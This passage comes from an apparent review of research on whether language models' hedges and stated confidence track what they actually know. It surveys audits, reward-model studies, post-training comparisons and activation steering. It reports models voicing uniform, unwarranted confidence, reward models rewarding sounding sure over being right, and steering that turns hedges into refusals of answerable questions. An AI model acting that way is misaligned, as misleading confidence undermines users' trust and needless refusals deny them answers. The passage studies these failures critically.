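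The markers were fairly predictable within a dataset. Marker values from one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences on the same task with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, but on a different dataset the error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its "likely" meant in one subject could easily misread it in another.

However, the predictions can be good even if the markers don't differ in meaning. If every marker had an MIC of 0.9, the predictions might be excellent and the markers useless. Liu and Cohan therefore measured how far apart the MIC values were within each dataset, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Four markers evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8 would have a coefficient of 0.45, and four spaced from 0.6 to 0.9 would have 0.15. The models' averages ran from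 0.08 to 0.29. The lowest averages, those of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correspond to roughly four markers spaced from 0.75 to 0.93. These models used words with quite different ordinary meanings for claims in which they had nearly the same confidence.

Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by MIC on every dataset and compared the rankings. Most models had an average correlation of at least 0.68, but much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models in this comparison, then, the presence of a hedge was much more informative than the choice between "possibly" and "probably".

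That is still better than complete flatness. On some datasets, the MIC values of larger models also formed several distinct clusters, which suggests that these models distinguish a few levels of uncertainty within a narrow range. However, the models were told to hedge, so the result describes what their hedges mean when they use them. In ordinary conversation, they may not hedge often enough to help a reader.

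MIC also has the main weakness of resampling. If a model's output includes "possibly" because the question looks like a trick, but the model gives the same wrong answer every time, MIC counts a useful warning as a hedge on a confident claim.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model uses "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 80 of them are right, the phrase has a confidence of 80%, whatever its usual meaning. The researchers prompted seven models to use markers on seven datasets and found a similarly narrow spread, with average coefficients of variation between 0.14 and 0.24. Part of this spread was probably noise from rare phrases, since the average fell from 0.20 to 0.12 when they raised the minimum number of uses from 10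 to 100.

The rankings also changed a great deal between datasets. The average correlation was 0.21, and the most consistent model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. Two studies that define a marker's meaning differently both found that models do not keep a stable scale of hedges across subjects.

The question formats limited the spread, so its narrowness is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Liu, Zong and colleagues expected a good set of markers to include some with an accuracy near zero, and they criticise the models because only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker below 10%. But most of their datasets consist of yes/no or multiple-choice questions. A guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, so even "I have no idea, but yes" should have an accuracy near 50%.

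Within a dataset, the markers' past accuracy predicted their later accuracy with an average calibration error of 8.2%, compared with 16.6% for confidence that the models stated as numbers. The researchers set each marker's value from the model's past results, whereas the models had to choose the numbers themselves, so the lower error does not establish that models express uncertainty better in words. A set of markers that all had the same accuracy could do just as well on this test, for the same reason that a constant confidence can have a perfect ECE.

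Models may struggle with hedging because they are poor at putting probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step separately by giving nine models forecasts from an imaginary system, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities for an event such as a flood. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

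GPT-5.4 was very good at describing likelihood, scoring 0.96 out of 1 for keeping the phrases in order. Its choices were on average only 0.08 away from the probabilities that experts assign to those phrases. Most of the smaller models did much worse. So at least one recent model has a usable scale of words for probability, and a lack of vocabulary is unlikely to explain any flatness in its ordinary answers. It may still be unable to detect its own uncertainty, or ordinary questions may not prompt it to mention that uncertainty.

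GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the forecast, and no model scored above 0.40. All nine kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". This may not be flattening, because the forecasts themselves differed little. The formula that generated them gave the sampled probabilities a standard deviation of at most about 0.07, even in the least certain forecasts, so a sensible person might have used the same phrase for most of them. The score also fell when a model left phrases unused, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge may penalise appropriate caution. When they scored the same choices against the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

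### Hedging in long arguments

In essays, language models may hedge too much rather than too little. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models. The human essays came from magazines, think tanks and sites such as Medium, and all predated ChatGPT. To make the topics comparable, Bakhshi turned each expert essay's central question into a prompt for one of four models.

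The analysis distinguishes two kinds of hedge. Genuine markers tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength, as in "some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory". Performed markers sound uncertain without specifying what is uncertain or why, such as a remark on how complex a subject is. The models' essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, or about one every nine sentences, compared with 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts. The models used 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than experts (0.283) but more than non-experts (0.182).

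A remark about complexity does not lower the certainty of any particular claim. An assistant with a thoughtful, modest character could make many such remarks and still flatten its expression of uncertainty by stating its weakest claims as firmly as its strongest. The endings of the models' essays also suggest this. Eighteen of their 75 essays left the central question open, compared with two of the experts' essays, and Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may have become a reflex.

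But the prompt included instructions to "engage honestly with uncertainty", take a clear position and acknowledge a counterargument, which no editor had given the human writers. Bakhshi thinks the request about uncertainty probably increased the models' genuine hedging and reduced performed hedging, so their everyday writing would look worse. The opposite is just as plausible, because a model that has to show it is engaging with uncertainty might well add a sentence about how complicated everything is. Generating the same essays without the request would settle this. Until someone does, the doubled rate applies only to essays written to this prompt.

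Bakhshi also found that the models spread their rhetorical devices more evenly. He divided each essay into 50-word windows and calculated how uniformly the devices fell across them:

> evenness = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ K

where K is the number of windows and p is the share of the essay's devices in each one. A perfectly uniform essay scores 1. The models averaged 0.753, the non-experts 0.697 and the experts 0.666, which fits the idea that people save rhetoric for the points that need it while models use it by habit.

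The measure covers devices such as three-part lists and rhetorical questions but not hedges, so this result doesn't show that models spread their hedges evenly. The choice of device may also explain some of the difference, since experts used more than twice as many rhetorical questions as the models, and writers often ask several in a row. Applying the same formula to hedges would test flattening more directly, especially if someone also checked which claims needed hedging.

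There are other reasons to treat the study as exploratory. A language model did the annotation, without a formal check against human coders. The label "genuine" describes only the form of a hedge, since nobody verified the evidence it referred to. Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models, which come from four companies with different approaches to character. The pattern might come from something the companies' training has in common, or from the shared prompt. With only 12 to 31 essays per model, the study could also have missed real differences.

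### Changes of register

Assistants do change how they speak when the user asks for a different kind of answer. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, gave eight models 104 questions, ranging from textbook facts to policy disputes and matters of taste. They asked each question in five ways. In one, the model had to report what experts generally believe, and in another it had to give its own position "as an agent with your own views".

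Two judge models labelled every sentence as a report of facts or other people's views, an expression of the speaker's own stance, or filler. The main measure, stance content density, is the share of non-filler sentences that express a stance. All eight models had a higher density when asked for their own view, but the average increase ranged from 0.091 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.552 for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. In an answer with ten non-filler sentences, that would be roughly one more stance sentence for Gemini and five or six more for Gemma.

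The setting also affected how often models took a stance. Asking a model to map the range of existing opinions suppressed its own stance as much as asking about expert consensus. Some models took a stance more often when the user stated a firm view and invited disagreement than when the user asked what they thought. A fixed character voice therefore doesn't make an assistant use the same register for every request.

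None of this shows that assistants vary their certainty with the evidence. A model can give its opinion more freely when invited and still sound equally sure of every opinion. The benchmark also compares answers to different prompts, not different claims within an answer. The questions included 15 claims that look settled but are disputed, which call for careful hedging, and 24 textbook facts, where a personal stance would be odd. Liu and Ren do not break down the results by category, so the most relevant comparison is missing.

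Their results show that counting phrases like "I think" is a poor way to measure stance. When asked neutrally for its take, a typical model used almost no first-person phrases, yet between 27% and 48% of its relevant sentences expressed a position. The stance labels also have weaknesses, because no human coders checked them and each model answered each prompt only once.

Liu and Ren attribute the large differences to the character that each company gives its models in post-training, rather than to ability. Their best evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed much less than the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 0.382. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two models from one company can differ in size, data and many details of training, and Liu and Ren had no access to this information.

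Models also sound less certain when they are working something out. Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before their final answer. Gani and colleagues scored how decisive these steps were for two open models on five datasets. The averages ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, well below the near-total certainty of the *MetaFaith* answers. One of the models, QwQ-32B, averaged 0.75 on olympiad maths problems, of which it got 87% right, and 0.55 on a set of very hard expert questions, of which it got 11% right.

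The pattern was inconsistent, since QwQ-32B sounded more certain on graduate-level science questions than on legal ones, although it got 47% of the science questions right and 82% of the legal ones. The scores also apply to whole steps instead of single claims, so they are not strictly comparable with those from *MetaFaith*. Still, they show that a model can write tentatively at length. The model may lose this doubt when it switches to the voice it uses to address people. A simpler explanation could be that anyone sounds less certain halfway through a problem than at the end. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether doubts that remain at the end of the trace also appear in the answer.

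### Models and instructions in the audits

The audits cover many models, but several of those models are old by now, and the prompts often dictated how the answers should sound.

| Audit | Models | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families | An answer of limited length; no mention of uncertainty by default |
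| Sadi and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, Nemotron 3 Super | An accurate and concise answer |
| Liu and Cohan | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, five Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | A succinct answer, with at most one marker per sentence when uncertain |
| Liu, Zong and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | A brief answer with an epistemic marker |
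| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1-mini, and seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters | One phrase from each of two fixed lists |
| Bakhshi | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A 1,500-word essay that takes a position and engages with uncertainty |
| Liu and Ren | DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 27B, GLM-5, Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 to 150 words of plain prose with no filler openings |

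None of these audits includes the strongest assistants available at the end of 2026. Claude, whose developer has written most openly about its character, appears only in the essay and stance studies, neither of which checks whether Claude's claims are true. The *MetaFaith* figures come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's assistants could be better or worse at marking uncertainty.

Developers publish their own tests of newer models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one component of honesty, along with truthfulness and avoiding deception. According to the summary, the model had the best results of any Claude tested on nearly every honesty measure. The evaluations cover false statements about the world and about the model's input, and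 whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. A model could improve on all of these by guessing less and giving in less often, even if the way it worded uncertainty stayed uniform.

The instructions in the table also make it hard to attribute flat answers to the voice, because requests for short, plain replies remove most of the greetings, jokes and asides by which a user would recognise a character. The answer "A.R. Rahman.", for example, expresses neither doubt nor personality. Post-training might still have taught the model to leave out doubt while teaching it a manner of speaking, but an audit of the finished assistant can't separate the two effects. In *MetaFaith*, the two models that had never been trained as assistants scored 0.45 and 0.47 by default, within the range of the models that had.

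## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Comparing a finished assistant with an earlier version of the same model shows the effect of training more directly than an audit does. Developers sometimes publish the base model, which has only learned to predict text, alongside the assistant they made from it. A few also publish versions from the stages in between. Differences between two such versions come from the training done between them.

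Post-training does much more than create a voice. It usually starts with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. These stages also improve the model's ability to follow instructions and often its accuracy, so a change in hedging could come from any of these effects. The comparisons still put a rough limit on how much harm the voice could have done. If hedges are as informative after post-training as before, the voice can't have made them much less informative, unless another part of the training offset the loss.

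### What raters and reward models favour

In an early comparison, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3 and Llama 2 models between June and November 2023. The models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly with an instruction to show how certain they were, and the study counted the epistemic markers in their answers. The base version of GPT-3 and the version with only supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed broadly the same reversal, though its smallest chat model still used more hedges.

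These models are now several generations old. Across the nine assistants in the study, answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, so hedges carried information after post-training. The comparison between stages covers only how often hedges and strengtheners appeared, so it can't show whether the gap in accuracy was wider before post-training.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Because the replies stopped before naming a city, the scores show that the model penalized the wording of hedges, but not whether the penalty would be smaller when the answer is wrong and the hedge is warranted.

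The human choices behind the reward model were less lopsided. In the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore disliked hedges without favouring strengtheners, but some may have been judging only accuracy. If hedged answers are wrong more often, as they were in the tests of the nine assistants, those raters would also reject them more often.

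A fairer test would hold the answer fixed and change only the confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by attaching random confidence scores to pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) than to the one with low confidence (0 to 3), even when the answer was the worse one in its pair. They also rated the worse answer above the better one much more often when the worse answer had a high score and the better one had a low score.

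Leng and colleagues then compared models before and after RLHF or direct preference optimization. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the earlier versions spread their stated confidence over much of the scale, while the later ones mostly used the top of it. They conclude that ordinary RLHF worsens both ECE and AUROC, but their results for Llama 3 8B don't support this. Across six datasets and two prompt styles, the model's ECE improved in nine of 12 comparisons, and its AUROC rose in six and fell in six.

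The ECE improved mainly because Llama got more answers right after RLHF. With step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Assuming this was true of Llama, its average stated confidence was already near the maximum before RLHF, at 0.985, and rose to 0.996 afterwards.

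The ordinary run was also a weak test of the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores, because none of its training prompts asked for a score. In another run, Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. When Llama answered science exam questions directly, its AUROC was 0.61 before RLHF, 0.65 after the ordinary run and 0.50 after the run with confidence scores. On the maths problems, the ECE of 0.895 and accuracy of 0.105 add up to 1, as they would if the model reported full confidence in every answer.

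A further run kept the added requests but used a reward model retrained to favour high confidence scores only on better answers. Llama's AUROC on the science questions was then 0.61, which suggests that the original reward model's bias had erased the distinction. The pattern did not hold for Mistral 7B, whose AUROC was 0.55 after the ordinary run, 0.54 after the run with confidence scores and 0.51 with the retrained reward model. There is therefore good evidence for one model that a reward for sounding sure flattened stated confidence. However, the training involved numbers attached to answers, not hedges in prose, and did not aim to create a persona.

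### The argument of *The Polite Liar*

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues most directly that post-training produces a uniformly confident voice. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for truth. According to DeVilling, human raters reward polished, accommodating answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, so a model learns to speak with "uniform assertoric force" whatever it knows. In one example, a model answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every reply reads "The answer is X", so the user cannot see the doubt.

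The paper makes a conceptual argument without new measurements, but the reward studies provide a partial test of it. They support the claim that training can penalise hedging, but not the idea that raters want a show of confidence. Raters slightly preferred plain statements to strengthened ones, and Zhou and colleagues' reward model scored the plain ones much higher. This may matter little in practice, since a plain statement usually sounds certain anyway.

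Other parts of the argument are too strong. DeVilling claims that "truth carries no gradient" in the reward landscape, meaning that training doesn't push a model towards accuracy. But Llama's accuracy on maths problems rose by 19 points in Leng and colleagues' ordinary RLHF run, and reward models usually picked the better answer when no confidence scores were attached. After ordinary RLHF, Llama's stated confidence also still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, which measures this, fell to chance on the science questions only when training directly rewarded high confidence scores.

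The evidence for politeness as the cause is even weaker. None of the reward data separates courtesy from accuracy or completeness. People also hedge to be polite, so a courteous persona could just as easily add too many hedges.

DeVilling proposes measuring the problem with a confidence-evidence ratio:

> Φ = average expressed confidence / average evidential support

A Φ of 1 is meant to show that confidence is proportional to the evidence. But like ECE, this ratio can miss uniform confidence. If a flat voice expresses 0.7 confidence in two claims with support of 0.9 and 0.5, Φ is exactly 1. The ratio would have to be calculated for each claim separately to detect the uniformity.

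### Stated confidence in three pairs of models

Instruction tuning can greatly raise a model's stated confidence without making that confidence more informative. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA. For each question, they took the option the model gave the highest probability. They then showed the model that choice and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the choice was correct.

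The table gives their results as percentages, with the base model first and the instruction-tuned model second.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |
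| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 |

Llama's stated confidence rose from 47–49% before tuning to 90–92% afterwards. Across the benchmarks, it varied by only 2.4 points before tuning and 1.4 points afterwards, although accuracy varied by 18 points and then 14. Tuning seems to have raised a stated confidence that already varied little between benchmarks. The base model's figures may not have reflected doubt at all, since a model trained only to continue text might give a number near 0.5 when asked for its confidence simply because that is a plausible continuation.

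Qwen's confidence level also shifted, by 9 to 12 points. The order of its confidence across benchmarks stayed the same but did not match its accuracy. Both versions were most confident on MMLU, where they were least accurate, and least confident on CommonsenseQA, where they were most accurate.

Mistral comes closest to flattening, because the range of its average confidence shrank from 37 points to about 2. But much of the lost variation had been misleading. The base model was more confident on MMLU than on ARC-Easy, though its accuracy on MMLU was 20 percentage points lower. After tuning, the small remaining differences in confidence followed the same order as accuracy.

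ECE improved in six of the nine cases and worsened in three. For Llama, it mostly reflects the overall level of confidence. On ARC-Easy, Llama's average confidence went from 33 points below its accuracy to 8 points above, so its ECE improved. On MMLU, its average confidence went from 16 points below its accuracy to 23 points above, so its ECE got worse.

These confidence figures are averages over entire benchmarks, and Proskurina and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results do not show whether tuning made confidence vary less from one answer to the next.

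They did find that tuning changed more than the way the models talked about confidence. They measured how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options, using normalised entropy:

> H = −Σ p log p / log M

Here p is the probability of each option and M is the number of options. The entropy H is 0 if all the probability is on one option and 1 if it is spread evenly. H fell after post-training in all nine comparisons. For example, Qwen's H on MMLU dropped from 0.430 to 0.131 while its accuracy stayed at about 72%. The calibration of these probabilities also got worse in every comparison. A higher stated confidence may therefore partly reflect a real change in how the model distributes its probability, which a change of voice alone would not explain.

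Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five step-by-step explanations for every question. After tuning, the five explanations shared more of their wording, on average, for every model and benchmark. This overlap is the study's closest measure of a uniform manner. If uniform wording and greater certainty were closely linked, the overlap should have increased mainly on questions where the model became surer of its answer.

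On ARC-Easy, Llama's answers became less certain on 38% of questions. Its explanations became more alike on 73% of the questions where its entropy fell and on 69% of those where it rose. Shared wording is a crude measure of tone, but these similar percentages give little sign that one change drives the other.

### Conflicting results in *MetaFaith*

On the *MetaFaith* benchmark, which compares decisiveness with intrinsic confidence, post-training seems to both help and hurt. Without instructions to express uncertainty, average cMFG was higher in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, rising from 0.47 to 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.45 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence fell from 0.65 to −0.09 for Llama. For Qwen it was low both before and after, at 0.14 and 0.05.

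Tulu 3 8B, an open model released at several stages of training, shows a similar fall. The correlation was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.08 after direct preference optimization, and 0.14 in the final version. Liu and colleagues describe Tulu 3's faithfulness as improving from stage to stage, which is true with the best prompt for each dataset, where cMFG rises from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55. With the plain prompt, cMFG stays at 0.40 for the first two stages and then falls to 0.38.

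Faithfulness can rise while the correlation falls because faithfulness depends on how close decisiveness is to confidence, and the correlation depends only on how well the ranking of claims by decisiveness matches their ranking by confidence. Suppose a model expresses three claims as follows:

| Model's confidence | Decisiveness before training | Decisiveness after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
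| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Before training, the wording is much too bold, but claims with higher confidence are still worded more decisively. After training, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so faithfulness rises from 0.60 to 0.75, but the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0. A reader of the later version would be less misled on average but would know less about which claim to trust.

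The real models may have reached the same result in a different way. The base models' cMFG scores were slightly below 0.5, the score a model gets by never hedging. This can happen if a model hedges claims it is confident in and states doubtful ones plainly. Such a model could improve its score by dropping its hedges. On the short factual questions of PopQA, Qwen's cMFG rose from 0.29 to 0.52, about what it would get by never hedging.

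The two measures also seem to cover different prompts. The cMFG scores above come from the plain prompt alone, while the correlation appears to pool 50 pairs of averages for each model, most of them from the four prompts that asked for uncertainty. Instruction-tuned models are more likely than base models to follow those four prompts, and a model that follows them will sound less certain on those runs whatever its confidence, which weakens the correlation.

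The scores fit this explanation. The four requests changed the Llama base model's average cMFG by at most 0.02, but raised the tuned model's by 0.04 or 0.05. Part of the apparent loss may therefore come from the tuned model responding more to instructions.

The correlation compares averages for whole datasets, so even the base model's 0.65 doesn't show that its hedges distinguished one claim from another. A rank correlation across individual claims, measured at each stage of training with only the plain prompt, would be much better evidence about flattening.

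### Training to reason

Post-training can also make a model sound less certain than its internal confidence suggests. Gani and colleagues found this in June 2026 when they compared two instruction-tuned models with versions further trained on reasoning. The training data, SYNTHETIC-1, contains two million long reasoning traces on maths and science, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows each model's averages before and after this training, with confidence estimated from word probabilities. AIME is a set of olympiad maths problems, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

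| Model | Dataset | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| | SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| | SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

After training, the models wrote roughly eight to ten times as much, with far more hesitation, self-questioning and correction. Their confidence changed much less than their wording, so they seem to have learned mainly the style of someone working through a difficult problem. This is a useful parallel to character training, which can also have a student model imitate another model's text. Here, that style made the students sound too cautious rather than too bold.

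That reading is less secure because confidence was measured from word probabilities. These show how predictable the text is, and a phrase like "wait, let me check" can be very predictable even when the claim it refers to is doubtful. A second estimate, which also draws on the model's internal activity, gave similar results, but it too is built from word probabilities. Gani and colleagues did not apply their resampling measure to these pairs.

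The comparison also omits accuracy. Another model of about the same size answered only 40% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly. If the retrained Llama did no better, its new average decisiveness of 0.46 may have been closer to its accuracy than its internal confidence of 0.79 was. Its calibration could therefore have improved even though its faithfulness fell. The averages also can't show whether the model hesitated as much on strong steps as on weak ones.

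A different kind of reasoning training was associated with higher faithfulness. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a model trained from the same base on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On a set of very hard expert questions, the cMFG* scores were 0.546 for Qwen3-8B and 0.785 for the distilled model. On legal questions, they were 0.586 and 0.793. Qwen3-8B's answers sounded much less certain than its word probabilities implied. The distilled model's answers were more decisive and its internal confidence was lower, so its expressed and internal confidence were closer together. Neither model is an earlier version of the other, so the comparison shows that two training methods can lead to different results, not that distillation repaired a fault in Qwen3-8B.

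DeepSeek-R1 was both less decisive and less confident than its distilled student on the expert questions and on SuperGPQA. Their cMFG* faithfulness scores on SuperGPQA were almost identical, at 0.769 for the teacher and 0.766 for the student. A developer who distils a persona from a teacher that hedges well therefore can't assume that the student will hedge the same claims, even if their faithfulness scores are similar.

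## How tone and doubt are represented inside models

Comparing two versions of a model can show that its hedging changed, but not whether the new voice caused the change. Researchers can look for a connection between tone and expressed doubt in the model's internal activity. If the two depend on separate parts of that activity, a developer could in principle change one without changing the other.

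A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction as a straight line of travel through that space. To find the direction for a property, they average the activations for examples that have the property and subtract the average for examples that lack it. How far a new point lies along that direction indicates how strongly the property is present.

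Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

> h ← h + α × r

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, r is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. The model's weights stay the same. If the push changes how the model hedges, the direction affects hedging rather than just correlating with it. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

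### A direction for expressed uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for such a direction in small instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They asked the models trivia questions and told them to hedge when unsure. A larger Llama model scored each answer's uncertainty from 0 to 1, roughly the reverse of decisiveness, with refusals at the top of the scale. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and subtracted the average for the questions with the most certain answers from the average for those with the most uncertain ones.

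The directions derived from three trivia datasets were very similar from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made all three models sound less certain, and subtracting it did the opposite. A language model had both chosen the examples and scored the results, which could have made the test circular, so Ji and colleagues derived a second direction from how closely answers resembled stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". This second direction had the same effect.

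Expressed uncertainty only partly matched uncertainty about meaning, measured as semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was computed here by asking a question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 2.3 if all ten differ. Its correlation with expressed uncertainty averaged only 0.28 to 0.34 in the three small models, and 0.60 in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

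The lowest correlation, 0.05 for the small Llama on PopQA, exaggerates the mismatch. That model consistently declined to answer 31% of the PopQA questions, and ten responses that all amount to "I don't know" count as perfect agreement. The measure therefore treats an admission of ignorance as a hedged answer given with high confidence. On another dataset, NQ-Open, the model consistently declined only about 3% of questions, but the correlation was still just 0.38.

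Ji and colleagues then steered answers that seemed likely to be wrong, and steered more strongly the further semantic entropy exceeded expressed uncertainty. The table gives averages over three datasets, before and after steering. A confident error is a wrong answer with little or no hedging.

| Model | Confident errors (%) | Refusals (%) | Correct answers (%) | Correlation with semantic entropy |
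|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 0.60 → 0.76 |

Confident errors fell in every model, but often because the model stopped answering. For the small Llama, they fell by 10.1 points, of which 6.7 came from giving fewer wrong answers and 3.4 from hedging wrong answers. For Qwen, they fell by 13.5 points, of which 8.5 came from hedging.

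In one example, pushing a model further along this direction turned a hedge into a refusal. Without a push, the model correctly named the Harlem when asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. With a moderate push, its answer included the words "not certain" but still gave the name. With a strong push, it responded that it could not verify the name. A voice that moved a model along this direction might therefore change whether it answers, as well as how sure it sounds.

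Some of the improvement depended little on which direction was used. On TriviaQA, steering the small Llama along the chosen direction cut confident errors from 23.3% to 19.0%, but steering it in random directions cut them to 20.1%. The choice of direction mattered much more on NQ-Open, where confident errors fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random directions.

A single direction for doubt is probably also a simplification. *U-Space* (2026) derived separate directions for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and missing information, with cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65. The directions overlap substantially but are not the same, so a persona could suppress one kind of doubt more than another. For example, an assistant might still ask what an ambiguous question means but stop mentioning that experts disagree.

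### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses 450 short puzzles to examine how one small model, Qwen3-4B, produces words of certainty and doubt. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the puzzle rules out red and white, the pencil "is" in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil "might" be there. Logic determines how certain the answer should be, so there is no need to estimate what the model knows.

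The model never expressed unwarranted doubt in English, but it often expressed certainty when the evidence left the answer open. It did this in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

To find the cause, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, tools that break a layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Certainty came from a broad mix of features that were active in both kinds of puzzle. Uncertainty depended on a few specialised features that overrode this default.

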